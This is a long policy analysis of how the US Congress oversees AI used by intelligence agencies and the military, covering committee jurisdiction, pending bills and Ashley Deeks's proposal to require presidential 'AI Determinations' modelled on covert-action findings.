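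For AI, the boundary that matters most is the one between the intelligence and armed services committees. Congress has worried that the Pentagon uses terms no statute defines, such as "operational preparation of the environment", for work that resembles intelligence. The label affects which committee hears about an activity and how soon. DeVine wrote that using such terms can let the Pentagon avoid the intelligence committees' stricter rules.

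The targeting software used in a single strike can fall under both the intelligence and the armed services committees. An intelligence agency's model might find a missile launcher in satellite images and send the location to Central Command, where Maven ranks it among the day's targets. The intelligence committees would oversee the agency's model, and the armed services committees would oversee Maven. If the strike hit a water truck instead, officials could tell each set of committees that the error arose in the system the other set oversees.

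The 2027 bills would keep this division. The AI incident-reporting programme in the House defence bill, which MeriTalk described, would cover systems across the Department of Defense, so it could record a failure at the NSA but not one at the CIA. Some overlap between committees is useful because one may notice what another has missed, but only if both can see the same records.

### Scarce technical skill

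In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science. The Government Accountability Office has rebuilt some of that capacity, but intelligence agencies have long resisted giving it access to their operations. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay that preceded her book, Deeks listed limited expertise, thin staffing and politics as reasons why Congress struggles to supervise secret programmes. She suggested a joint committee on AI with permanent staff to serve as an in-house think tank.

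More reports alone would not solve this. Patel doubted that members and their staff could evaluate detailed information about AI systems even if the agencies provided it. An agency could truthfully tell a committee that its screening model is 97 per cent accurate. If the model is equally accurate for threats and harmless people, and only 1 in 1,000 of the people it screens is a real threat, it will flag about 30 harmless people for every real threat. A staff member who doesn't know some statistics might be reassured by the accuracy figure and not ask about false alarms.

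### The Senate's study of CIA detention

The strongest evidence against calling oversight weak is the Senate Intelligence Committee's study of how the CIA detained and interrogated terrorism suspects after 2001. The study was prompted by a December 2007 report in The New York Times that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Committee staff reviewed written records of those sessions, and their findings led the committee to vote 14–1 in March 2009 for a full investigation.

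The staff went through more than six million pages of CIA documents and wrote a report of about 6,700 pages. The committee published a summary in December 2014. It concluded that the CIA had held at least 119 people, at least 26 of whom did not meet the legal standard for detention that President Bush had set in a secret memorandum in September 2001. It also concluded that the interrogations had been far harsher than the CIA had described, and that the agency had given Congress, the White House and the Justice Department inaccurate information about how well the interrogations worked.

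The CIA admitted serious failings but denied that it had systematically misled anyone, and it maintained that detainees had provided useful intelligence. Republican members objected that the committee's staff had not interviewed the officials involved, though a criminal investigation made interviews difficult at the time. These objections cast much more doubt on the committee's judgments about motive and effectiveness than on its count of prisoners or its description of what CIA cables recorded.

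A committee with determined staff can find out what an agency did and show that earlier briefings were wrong. But the CIA's interrogation programme started in 2002, and the agency did not tell the full committee about its harshest techniques until September 2006, hours before President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. President Obama had already ended it when the committee's investigation began. During the investigation, CIA employees searched computers that the agency had set aside for the committee's staff, and the CIA's director apologized for this in 2014. The committee's work did contribute to a lasting restriction, the 2015 law that limits interrogators to the techniques in the Army's field manual.

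The study depended on CIA officers having written down what they did. A committee investigating an AI system in the same way would need logs in place of the cables.

### What the double black box adds

Deeks uses the term "double black box" for the combination of government secrecy and AI whose workings are hard to explain. Officials can lift the secrecy for a member of Congress with a right to know. But even with full access to a system, the member may not understand its decision, because the users and even the programmers of a large model may be unable to say why it produced a particular answer.

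Suppose an intelligence agency's model misidentifies a driver carrying flour in Yemen as an arms courier. An analyst includes the claim in a report, and the military kills the driver.

A member of the House committee might never learn that AI was involved. Patel, summarising Deeks, wrote that legislators may not know whether officials used AI to produce a key intelligence report, how much autonomy a weapon had, or what part it played in killing civilians. They may therefore not know which incidents to investigate. If the member does hear about the driver, she still has to find out whether the analyst made an unusual mistake or the model makes the same mistake every week.

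An agency lawyer gets involved earlier, when he advises on whether the agency may use the model at all. He needs to know what data the developers trained it on and whether the agency could lawfully use that data. Deeks expects lawyers to have trouble tracing the data, particularly if a contractor trained the model. The lawyer could also approve the model for sorting shipping records, and analysts could start using it on people a month later.

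The inspector general must later decide who was at fault. Ordinarily, she would ask the analyst what evidence he had relied on. Here he might answer that the model gave the driver a high score and had usually been right before. Responsibility could lie with the analyst, the official who bought the model, the company that trained it or the commander who acted on the report. Deeks warns that this makes it even harder to assign blame.

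### Could AI be easier to audit than people?

On one view, a well-maintained AI system would be easier to inspect than the analyst it replaced. Software can record every input, output and change, and an inspector can run the system again. An inspector cannot directly examine an analyst's reasoning, and people forget their reasons, invent better ones later and sometimes lie.

An inspector could test the model that identified the driver as a courier on 1,000 earlier identifications whose outcomes the agency now knows, giving it only the facts available at the time and counting its mistakes. She could then change one detail of the driver's file, such as his home town, and see whether the model still identified him as a courier. Nobody could run these tests on an analyst, because an analyst cannot forget how a case ended.

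The reply is right about what is technically possible, but it assumes somebody kept the right records. The inspector needs the version of the model the agency used, the data it received and the instructions it was given. A company may have replaced the model since. Many models also give different answers to the same question, so she would have to run each case repeatedly and might never reproduce the original result. A high error rate would show that the agency should not have trusted the model, but it would not explain why the model chose this driver.

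Logs also contain little information about the people using the software. Even an exact record of how long an analyst spent on the identification would not show whether he had checked the evidence.

Congress took a step towards better records in section 6602 of the fiscal year 2026 intelligence act, which requires each agency to track and evaluate the performance of the AI it buys or builds. In the explanatory statement, the committees said this should include continuing tests in real-world conditions, when an agency would retrain or retire a system, and the origin of the system's data. But agencies need to document the data's origin only if that information is "readily available". That wording could excuse them when a contractor holds the data, which is the situation Deeks worries about.

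Whether AI is easier to audit will therefore depend less on the technology than on which records the law requires agencies and companies to keep, and on whether anyone independent can read them.

### Inspectors general and the privacy board since 2025

Inspectors general, the people best placed to read those records, have become less secure in their jobs. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law required. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors who had sued, partly because Trump could remove them again after giving proper notice. In 2020 Trump had removed the intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, who had alerted Congress to a whistleblower's complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine.

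The House's 2027 bill would give the intelligence community's inspector general the same law enforcement powers that inspectors general of cabinet departments have. Christopher Fox, the current inspector general, supports the change. In a statement for a closed meeting in June, he argued that such powers could have exposed past intelligence abuses sooner and preserved the evidence. The powers might well help him investigate an official who deletes logs, but they would not stop a president from firing him.

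The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent agency within the executive branch that reviews counterterrorism programmes and can read classified files. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member. Two of the removed members sued and won in district court that May, but an appeals court blocked their return.

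Deeks has proposed an expert board for national security AI, which could be modelled on the privacy board. The privacy board has already examined some uses of AI, including facial recognition at airports, but Patel wrote that it would need a much larger mission and budget to cover all intelligence AI. Members of a new board would also need some protection against dismissal, or a president could stop its work in the same way. Patel also made a less ambitious suggestion, that Congress could set minimum staffing levels for the agencies' own privacy and civil liberties offices and have those offices report directly to the committees.

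### AI in the bills for fiscal year 2027

The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its 2027 intelligence bill by 14 votes to 3 on 21 May 2026, according to *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. The bill has eleven sections on AI. The committees would learn the most about how the agencies use AI from the sections below.

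| Section | What it would require | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 702 | A review of AI in the "lethal targeting cycle", with a report to the committees and policies to reduce the risks | The director of national intelligence would be reviewing agencies that he or she leads |
| 703 | A review of how agencies label AI-generated intelligence and control what AI agents can access | The review falls to a chief AI officer, a post that may be vacant |
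| 705 | Recurring reports on any novel use of AI, before deployment | What counts as "novel" |
| 706 | Labels on AI outputs that help to develop lethal targets | Whether the output was right |
| 707 | Research on how the agencies' AI could cause accidental escalation | Whether anyone acts on the findings |

Section 705 would do the most to move the committees from waiting for alarms to looking for problems themselves. The reports would cover the risks and advantages of a proposed use and the plans for further testing, according to Senator Mark Kelly's office in *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*. But an agency could treat a model upgrade as not novel, as the Pentagon could under Gillibrand's bill. The president could also apply his December 2025 reservation that he will give advance notice only where feasible.

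Section 706 addresses the problem of the flour truck more directly. Kelly's office said the labels must be visible to every user, including military personnel, so they can recheck the output where appropriate. Investigators could also use the labels to identify which reports to pull. The labels might help little in a headquarters where nearly every report has one.

The House committee approved its own version in July. According to Federal News Network, it would "significantly" increase funding for frontier AI in intelligence and cyber missions, but the unclassified text gives no figure. It would also write into law the post of chief AI officer, who would advise the director and lead the agencies' plans for adopting AI. The Biden administration appointed one, but Federal News Network could not establish whether the post was still filled. Patel has pointed out a conflict in such posts, since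 the same person is often responsible for both spreading the technology and making sure it is safe.

The 2026 act became law as part of the NDAA. If the 2027 bills are also included in the NDAA, they will depend on its uncertain negotiations over Iran and the defence budget.

### What the new majorities plan

The Democrats who take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 have promised much more oversight. Himes plans to investigate what he calls retaliatory firings at the agencies, the administration's relationships with defence and intelligence contractors, and covert efforts overseas. Legal 500 reports that Democrats have also pledged to examine Pentagon contracts and investments from the first two years of Trump's term. The inquiries into contractors could extend to AI companies, though Himes has not announced an inquiry specifically into AI.

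Mark Warner, who is in line to chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, has made AI one of his first goals. He told WVTF that he wants government and industry experts to test AI tools before companies release them (*Both Virginia senators likely to be chairmen of important committees*, 2026). Such tests could show whether a model is dangerous or unreliable in general, but they would not show his committee how the CIA later uses it.

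NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list of* (2026) noted that the new committee chairs will be able to subpoena records and compel testimony. The House must first adopt its rules on subpoenas, and The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress’s Key Committees* (2026) found no announcement of what those rules would be. If an official ignores a subpoena, the committee can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department answers to the president. Suing to enforce the subpoena could take years.

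Control of the committees gives Democrats a political reason to investigate, which was missing in 2025 and 2026. But it does not give them more cleared staff or people who understand machine learning, and the agencies will still hold the records. The chairs could start by requesting the performance evaluations that section 6602 already requires. Trump did not name that section among his objections to the act, and an agency that had not done the evaluations would have to admit it.

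## How covert action is controlled, and the proposal to treat AI the same way

Congress requires more of the president before a covert action than before almost any other secret activity. The president must personally approve the operation in writing and normally has to tell members of Congress before it starts. Since 2023, Ashley Deeks has argued that the president should do much the same before the government uses its riskiest AI systems.

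### Covert and clandestine operations

The federal statute *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. 3093) defines a covert action as a US government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". If the State Department openly pays for a foreign radio station, that is not a covert action, because the government's role is public. The NSA secretly reading a foreign minister's email is not one either, because the statute excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. It also excludes traditional counterintelligence, diplomacy, law enforcement and military activities.

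DeVine distinguishes clandestine operations, in which the government conceals the operation itself, from covert actions, in which it conceals its own role and the effects may be obvious to everyone. If CIA officers hide a microphone in a rocket factory, the operation is clandestine and probably ends when somebody finds the microphone. If they secretly arrange for the factory to burn down, the action is covert, because the government is hiding its role in a fire that the whole city can see.

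An agency can use the same AI model to collect intelligence or to conduct a covert action. It is collecting intelligence when it uses a language model to translate intercepted phone calls. If it uses the model to write posts under false names and turn voters against a foreign government, it is conducting a covert action and needs the president's approval.

Clandestine intelligence work needs no such approval, but agencies may still have to tell Congress about it. Under a 2017 intelligence directive that DeVine describes, a new collection technique is reportable if it departs significantly from earlier ones. The agency itself decides whether an activity should be reported, and generally has 14 days from that decision to notify Congress. It could therefore decide not to report an AI system on the grounds that the system merely speeds up what its analysts already did.

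### The finding and the notice to Congress

Before a covert action, the president must determine that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. He records this in a finding, which has to meet several conditions:

- It names every agency that may fund the action or take a significant part in it.
- It specifies whether he expects to use third parties outside the government's control, such as a foreign intelligence service.
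- It cannot approve anything that has already happened, apart from a short allowance for emergencies.
- It cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or of any US statute.

No agency may spend money on a covert action until the president has issued a finding. In an emergency, he can decide before the finding is written, provided that someone records the decision at the time and a written finding follows within 48 hours.

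The president must report the finding in writing to both intelligence committees before the action begins. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" he can limit the report to the Gang of Eight: the chairs and ranking minority members of the two committees, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. He must give the eight his reasons in writing. The other committee members learn that the finding exists and get a general description of it. Within 180 days the president must either give all committee members access to the finding or send the eight a new statement of reasons. He can keep renewing the restriction by sending new reasons each time.

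The statute also allows for cases when the president tells nobody in Congress beforehand. He must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay, but the statute sets no fixed deadline. President George H. W. Bush, who signed it in 1991, told Congress that he expected to give notice in these cases within a few days but that the Constitution might let him wait longer.

Even when Congress receives notice on time, a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code allows an intelligence activity to begin without the committees' approval.

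The president must also report significant changes to a covert action, and significant new undertakings under an existing finding, in the same way as the finding itself. To decide whether an undertaking is significant, he must consider, among other things, whether it risks lives, needs wider authority, costs a lot or could seriously damage diplomatic relations if it leaked. If the CIA had a finding to spread propaganda and then wanted to arm rebels, supplying the weapons would almost certainly count as significant. The committees are also entitled to be told about significant failures and to request documents, including the legal basis for the action.

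Finally, the statute bans covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". The ban depends on intent, so if the CIA invents a story for readers in another country and Americans end up sharing it online, the agency has not broken the rule unless it meant to reach them.

These rules came from scandals. When President Eisenhower authorized the CIA to overthrow Iran's government in 1953, no statute required him to tell Congress. Congress first required findings in December 1974, and the Church Committee's investigation the next year led to the permanent committees that now receive them. Most of the current statute dates from 1991 and responds to the Iran-Contra affair, in which President Reagan's administration secretly sold missiles to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Reagan signed one finding after a shipment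 had taken place, which the law now forbids. He signed another in January 1986 and did not tell Congress. Months later, while that finding was still secret, the CIA's director agreed in writing to notify the Senate committee before an ongoing operation supplied significant military equipment for the first time, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006).

### Traditional military activities

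Congress excluded "traditional military activities" from covert action without defining them. DeVine quotes the best guide to the term, a statement by the House and Senate negotiators who wrote the 1991 law. They meant activities by military personnel, under the direction and control of a US military commander, that relate to hostilities that are under way or for which the government has at least approved planning. The US role in the overall operation must be public, or the government must intend to acknowledge it, but the particular activity can remain secret. For example, soldiers could sabotage a radar station a week before an acknowledged air campaign without a presidential finding.

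Title 10 of the U.S. Code contains much of the law on the armed forces, and Title 50 much of the law on intelligence, so officials use the two numbers as shorthand for the two sets of rules. The raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011 shows how little the difference may depend on what happens on the ground. Navy SEALs carried it out under a military chain of command, but Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, has described it as a covert action. The same men could have flown the same helicopters to the same house as a military operation. Under current rules, the choice would have these effects:

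| | Covert action (Title 50) | Military operation (Title 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential finding | Required | Not required |
| Who in Congress is told | The intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight | The Armed Services and Appropriations committees |
| When | Normally before the raid | In writing within 48 hours after it |

The executive decides, at least at first, whether an activity needs a presidential finding, and the committees do not always agree. In 1990 the Senate Intelligence Committee took the view that some secret preparations for a possible military operation need a finding, including efforts to influence public opinion in the target country while hiding US sponsorship. The Pentagon classes such preparations as traditional military activities, which do not need one. If the military used a language model to run thousands of false local accounts in a country it might soon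 invade, it would need a finding under the committee's 1990 view but not under the Pentagon's.

Congress settled a similar argument over cyber operations in the Pentagon's favor. Officials had debated for years whether secret military cyber operations were covert actions, and the defense act for fiscal year 2019 declared them traditional military activities, even where there are no hostilities. If Cyber Command sent an AI agent to disable computers at a foreign weapons laboratory, the president would not have to sign a finding. DeVine notes that the secretary of defense notifies the defense committees of such sensitive operations in writing within 48 hours. If the CIA used the same agent on the same computers and meant to hide the US role, the president would have to sign a finding and, in most cases, report it to Congress before the operation began.

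### Deeks's AI Determination

A great deal of risky AI falls outside all of these rules because the government uses it openly, or uses it to analyse information and not to influence anyone. Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposed a law for high-risk uses that existing reporting statutes miss. She had been a deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council until the year before. She named four kinds of tool that carry the highest risks:

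- tools that could start an armed conflict or the use of nuclear weapons autonomously;
- tools that begin using physical force autonomously;
- tools that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people;
- tools that might cause dangerous international tension if an adversary discovered them.

She also offered a general test, under which the law would cover any tool that puts lives at significant risk, or that could foreseeably do serious harm to US diplomatic or military relations if word of it leaked. Her wording closely follows the covert action statute's language on significant undertakings. The test would probably cover more than her four examples do. Maven does not use force autonomously, because it recommends targets rather than firing at them, but a mistaken recommendation can get people killed. Congress would have to specify whether the law covers such software.

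The president could not authorize a covered tool until he had signed an "AI Determination", in which he would:

1. briefly describe the tool;
2. determine that using it is necessary to promote US national security;
3. identify the agency or agencies that may use it;
4. assess that its use would not violate the Constitution or US law;
5. conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Suppose the Army wants a model to tell soldiers at checkpoints in an occupied city which drivers to detain. The war is public, so this is not covert action and the president does not have to sign a finding. Under Deeks's proposal, he would have to sign a determination stating that the model compares faces and phone records with lists of known fighters, that the Army needs it to stop car bombs, that only the Army may use it, and that detaining people on this basis is lawful. He would also have to conclude that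 preventing attacks is worth the risk of detaining innocent drivers, a judgment the covert action statute does not expressly require. Deeks did not say that the determination must include the model's error rate, but it is hard to see how anyone could weigh the risk honestly without it.

The president would notify certain congressional committees within a short time of signing, and would then have to keep them "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures and changes in how the agencies use the tool. Deeks did not specify which committees, or require the president to notify them before the agencies start using the tool, so her notification requirement is less strict than the covert action statute's.

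She also suggested a broader version of the ban on influencing American politics. It would cover uses of high-risk AI that are highly likely to influence US politics or public opinion, as well as those intended to. A deepfake the government made for a foreign audience could break this rule if it was likely to spread in the US, even if nobody intended that.

Deeks offered several ways to adjust the plan. If presidential approval proved too slow or burdensome, Cabinet-level officials could sign the determinations for their own agencies' tools and send them to the committees that oversee those agencies. Congress could shorten or lengthen the list of covered tools. It could also write separate laws for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which have different missions, legal powers and oversight committees.

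### What the signature is supposed to achieve

Deeks claims three benefits: the president himself would approve the riskiest uses, senior officials and lawyers would have a chance to debate them, and Congress would know that these uses exist.

The president's signature matters most after something goes wrong. Reagan said he had not known about the diversion of money to the Nicaraguan rebels, and no document he had signed proved otherwise. A president who had signed a determination for the checkpoint model could not say that the Army had adopted it without his knowledge. The Cabinet-level variant would be faster but would lose much of this accountability.

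Preparing the document would prompt debate inside the executive. In several administrations, a group of lawyers from different agencies has reviewed draft findings, and Deeks expects a similar group to form for AI. She argues in *Losing public law values*, a Miller Center extract from her 2025 book, that secrecy can make policies worse because fewer people work on them. A president could set up such reviews without a new law, as she pointed out in Just Security, and could copy the procedures the Obama and Biden administrations used for targeted killings.

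The lawyers' ability to restrain anyone depends on whether they can safely object. At a panel on the book in September 2025, law professor Martin Lederman said that intelligence officials under Trump had to give the president the intelligence he wanted or be fired, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box*. If lawyers feel the same pressure, they could produce a well-drafted determination approving a tool they should have rejected.

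Notice to Congress is the most dependable of the three benefits, although the committees would still be short of staff and technical skill. If they knew that the Army was using a model to choose whom to detain, they could at least ask for the model's test results and any complaints about it.

Notice would not explain why the model chose a particular driver. Deeks conceded this on Lawfare's podcast in July 2025. She thought regular questions from Congress could still help indirectly, because officials who expect to be asked why a system made a choice will want systems that provide reasons. She also warned that a model can produce a plausible but false explanation. If a system had a poor record, Congress could cut off funding until the system reached a set level of accuracy, which would not require anyone to understand how it works internally.

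### What changed in the 2025 book

*The Double Black Box* keeps the idea of a framework law. According to Patel's review, Deeks now also draws on the reporting rules for risky offensive cyber operations and wants notice of certain AI decisions, modeled on the War Powers Resolution. The clearest change is that the book would prohibit AI in nuclear command and control. In 2023 she had listed tools that could start the use of nuclear weapons among those needing a determination, which implied that a president could approve one.

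She has kept presidential approval in her proposal. On the podcast she proposed that the president approve "very high risk" uses after hearing from the national security agencies and their lawyers, and she made the same recommendation in a March 2026 lecture that Handrinos summarised. She concentrates on procedure because people who disagree about what the government should do with AI may still agree on how it should decide.

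### Bills that resemble the proposal

No bill has clearly adopted the AI Determination. *The Artificial Intelligence Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation (AWARE) Act* (2024), from Senator Welch's office, describes an early attempt to give Congress better information about AI in weapons, targeting and decision support. Kirsten Gillibrand's 2026 bill comes closest to Deeks's plan. The bill's approval and notice rules do not mention the covert action statute, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

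| | Covert action finding | Deeks's AI Determination | Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The president | The president, or a Cabinet-level official in one variant | An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior |
| Main test | Necessary for a foreign policy objective and important to national security | Necessary, lawful, and worth the risk | Tested, legally reviewed, documented and monitored |
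| Who is told | The intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight | Committees to be chosen | The Armed Services Committees |
| When | Before the action, with exceptions | Soon after signature | 15 days before first deployment, or up to 48 hours after it in extraordinary circumstances |

Senator Gillibrand's bill would accept a less senior signature but require much more evidence. Under the U.S. Senate text, the notice must summarise the tests, describe the safeguards and identify the people accountable for decisions. *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026), from Gillibrand's office, explains that companies supplying frontier models would have 72 hours to report security breaches to the Pentagon and seven days to report worrying behaviour by a model. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress. The covert action statute relies on the agencies to report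 their own failures, whereas under the bill some of the information would come from suppliers.

For the intelligence agencies, the nearest equivalent is section 705 of the Senate's 2027 intelligence bill, which requires reports on novel uses of AI before deployment but does not require the president's signature. If both measures passed, the result would roughly resemble Deeks's variant with separate laws, and notice would still go to different committees. Adam Schiff's weapons bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would narrow that gap by counting both the Intelligence and the Armed Services committees among the "appropriate committees".

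The nuclear prohibition in Deeks's book has found more support than the requirement for the president's signature. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) described a Democratic bill that would stop AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, and the Senate committee put a similar ban in the base text of its defence bill. Elissa Slotkin told NOTUS in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* that inclusion in the base text means both parties agree. This is some evidence against Deeks's view that procedure is easier to agree on than substance, though few questions about military AI are as easy to agree on as this one.

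## Where the comparison with covert operations fails

Deeks's proposal assumes that high-risk AI resembles covert action closely enough for much the same procedure to work. Her reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. Covert actions are secret, risky and attributable to the president.
2. The requirement for a finding has disciplined them.
3. High-risk uses of AI are also secret, risky and attributable to the president.
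4. A similar procedure would therefore discipline high-risk AI.

In a covert action the government hides its own role, whereas with military AI it often admits to having the tool but hides the details. The head of CENTCOM publicly confirmed that his forces used AI against Iran, but outsiders do not know how often the software was wrong. Telling Congress that a tool exists may therefore add little unless the notice also covers how the tool performs.

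Martin Lederman has questioned whether AI needs special treatment. According to Virginia Law Weekly, he asked at the 2025 panel on Deeks's book whether generally accurate AI differs in kind from the secret techniques intelligence agencies already use. Most of those techniques do not need the president's signature. But Congress cannot easily tell whether a secret AI tool is accurate, and a new procedure could help it find out.

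A single covert action can also cause a diplomatic crisis, while a targeting tool may do most of its harm through many small errors. If software wrongly nominates 20 of 2,000 targets and officers catch half of the mistakes, US forces will carry out ten wrong strikes, and the president will probably not have heard of any of them beforehand.

Covert actions were not reliably attributable to the president until Congress required findings in 1974. Chesney, in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* (2020), explains that the law ended "deniability", which had let a president plausibly claim not to have known about an operation. This helps Deeks's case, since a signature could make the use of AI attributable to the president in the same way. But the signature has to concern something close to what went wrong. A president who approved arming a rebel group cannot easily disown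 the weapons. If he approved a targeting tool in January and it selected a school bus in June, he could say that nobody had shown him the target.

### Did findings discipline covert action?

Chesney makes a good case that a president who must take written responsibility for an operation has a selfish reason to screen out bad ideas. Administrations therefore set up reviews within the National Security Council system, where the State Department, for example, can object before the president signs. Chesney accepts that the reviews slow decisions and may stop some good but risky ideas.

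Procedures for approving covert action have a mixed record. The Reagan administration issued formal ones in January 1985. Later that year, Reagan signed a finding that retroactively approved arms shipments to Iran, and his national security adviser, John Poindexter, later testified that he had torn up the signed copy. In this case the procedures did not prevent the operation or preserve the record of its approval.

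The CIA's detention programme is a closer warning for AI. President Bush's secret memorandum of September 2001 authorized the CIA to capture and detain people as a covert action, but the Senate's study found that it did not mention interrogation. A determination that approved an AI tool in similarly general terms could also omit the use that later did the most harm.

These two scandals do not prove that findings fail, because the public would probably never hear about reckless proposals that lawyers quietly stopped. There is reasonable evidence that findings usually establish who approved an operation, but only anecdotal evidence that they prevent bad ones. Deeks notes that Congress needed years and several versions to arrive at the current statute, so a first law on AI would probably need amending too.

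### How AI differs from a covert action

Faiza Patel has made the main published objection to the comparison, and other writers have made parts of the argument against it. The rest can be inferred from the wording of the covert action statute and from how companies supply AI models.

Patel objects that notice rules are designed for separate, identifiable actions, while AI that supports battlefield command may run continuously in the background. A covert action has an objective and a beginning. A headquarters, however, might use a frontier model to summarise a report at 9:00 and to rank targets at 9:05. A president required by law to report the use of AI would have no obvious moment to do so.

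A finding can cover a programme that lasts for years, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Jeremy Watford, an Army lawyer, describes how this came about in *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (2023). The 1974 law covered everything the CIA did abroad except intelligence collection, including many activities too minor for a president to consider. Congress and the executive eventually agreed that significant activities needed their own findings, but regular operations could go ahead under a programme.

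An AI law could make the same distinction. But even a broad covert programme has an objective, such as supplying one rebel group, and a lawyer can check whether a new activity falls within it. Approval to "use this model" would set no such limit, so the president would have to approve a task and a place, such as finding missile launchers in Iran.

The number of signatures is a related problem, which Patel does not raise. A president could not approve each use of a targeting tool, since at the Pentagon's stated pace in Iran there would have been one about every three minutes. Deeks avoids this by having him approve the tool instead. But the Pentagon alone has more than 300 AI projects. If a tenth of them were high-risk and each needed a new signature four times a year as its model changed, he would sign 120 determinations a year. He could sign that many, but he probably would not think hard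 about each one, and Chesney's argument depends on the president feeling personally responsible.

The two procedures would also have different triggers. An activity abroad counts as covert action only if the government intends to hide its role, and officials know what they intend, even if they argue about the exceptions. An AI law would depend on the technique used, which is harder to define. Suppose two programs rank the same trucks as targets, one using a neural network and the other using 40 rules that a sergeant wrote. Both could lead to the same deaths, but the law might cover only the neural network. An agency could also avoid review by describing its software as ordinary analytics. Congress could prevent much of this by covering any software that nominates targets, regardless of technique. Deeks already considers the risk to lives and foreign relations in her test, though she applies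 it only to AI.

Covert action is aimed abroad, but a model that sorts intercepted messages from Yemen could sort Americans' messages without any change to the software. At the panel on Deeks's book, law professor Alan Rozenshtein warned that a president could use AI to tailor government messages into effective propaganda and to monitor whether federal workers follow his priorities. The covert action statute would not apply if a president did either openly at home.

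Deeks's proposal would cover some of these domestic uses through its rules on prosecutions and on influencing American opinion. But none of the five points in her proposed determination requires the president to say whether a tool may process Americans' data. Congress could add that requirement and have the determinations sent to the judiciary committees as well. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI told agencies to list their "high impact" national security systems each year. Patel suggests that Congress could require unclassified summaries of those lists, which would give the public some information.

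Finally, private companies build many of these systems and keep changing them. The U.S. Code exempts government contractors from the rule that a finding must disclose third parties, so a company that supplied a model for a covert action under contract could go unnamed. An AI law would need to name the company and the version of the model, because the software the president approved in March may not be the software in use in July. On a classified network the agency may control when it installs an update, so it can know that the model has changed. It may still not know how the new version behaves. Patel quotes Deeks's own warning that companies could misrepresent how reliable their systems are. (Companies can also refuse some uses altogether, which the next section covers.)

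### A tool that nominates targets every day

Suppose Central Command uses a model to nominate 500 targets a day in a publicly acknowledged war, and officers review each one before an attack. The US role is not hidden, so the president does not have to sign a finding. Under Deeks's proposal, he would sign a determination if the law Congress passed covered decision-support software.

He would describe the tool as searching drone footage for missile launchers. He would determine that US forces need it to destroy launchers before they fire, that Central Command may use it, that this use is lawful, and that the benefits outweigh the risk of hitting civilian trucks. He would not see any of the 500 daily nominations.

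After that, much would depend on what counted as a significant change, a term the covert action statute does not define. Its factors for judging a new undertaking offer some guidance. Risk to life is of little use here, because a targeting tool puts lives at risk from its first day. The other factors would catch some changes and miss others:

| What changes | Would the covert action factors call for a new notice? |
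|---|---|
| The tool starts nominating people as well as launchers | Probably, because officials would need wider authority |
| Central Command starts using it in a second country | Probably, because exposure could damage diplomatic relations |
| The company supplies a new version of the model | Unclear, because officials may need no new authority or money |
| Commanders cut the review of each target from ten minutes to one | Probably not, although officers would miss more mistakes |

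The last two changes could matter most to the people on the ground. Congress could list both in the law as events that require notice.

Even then, committee members would not know how the engineers had translated the president's approval into software. On Lawfare's podcast, Deeks described an experiment in which Lisa Shay and her colleagues asked 52 programmers to encode a speed limit and apply it to real driving data. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. Their programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers, partly because the groups disagreed on how long someone had to speed before it counted. "Military vehicle" is much vaguer than a speed limit. The engineers would have to decide, for example, how the tool should treat a pickup truck parked beside a launcher, and the determination would probably not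 mention that decision.

Existing law would not fill the gap. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations*, the secretary of defense must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after certain operations. Chesney explains that Congress wanted the law to cover killing or capturing people outside recognized areas of hostilities, so most strikes in an open war would not qualify. If one did, the committees would learn about the strike but not necessarily about the software.

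### An autonomous cyber defence

Suppose Cyber Command wants a system that protects military networks and can disable an attacker's computers abroad without waiting for human approval. A finding cannot approve a counterattack after it happens, and even the emergency allowance applies only if the president has already made a decision. So he would have to approve the counterattacks as a group before anyone switched the system on.

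A useful approval would specify the networks the system may defend, the countries where it may act, and what it may do there. It might let the system disconnect a hostile server but not erase the server's data, and prohibit interfering with hospitals, power stations or air traffic control. In practice the president would be approving rules for using force, which is closer to a traditional presidential decision than approving software is.

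A change in those rules would clearly be significant, but other changes could be harder to notice. Deeks wrote in 2020 that some autonomous systems can keep learning after deployment, so their behaviour could change without an update from the company or a decision by an official. She also described Voltron, a Pentagon project from 2017 that used AI to find, patch and exploit software flaws. The contract set out defensive uses, but the system could also be used for hacking. An operator might need only to change a setting to go from patching a flaw to exploiting it, although the legal consequences would be very different.

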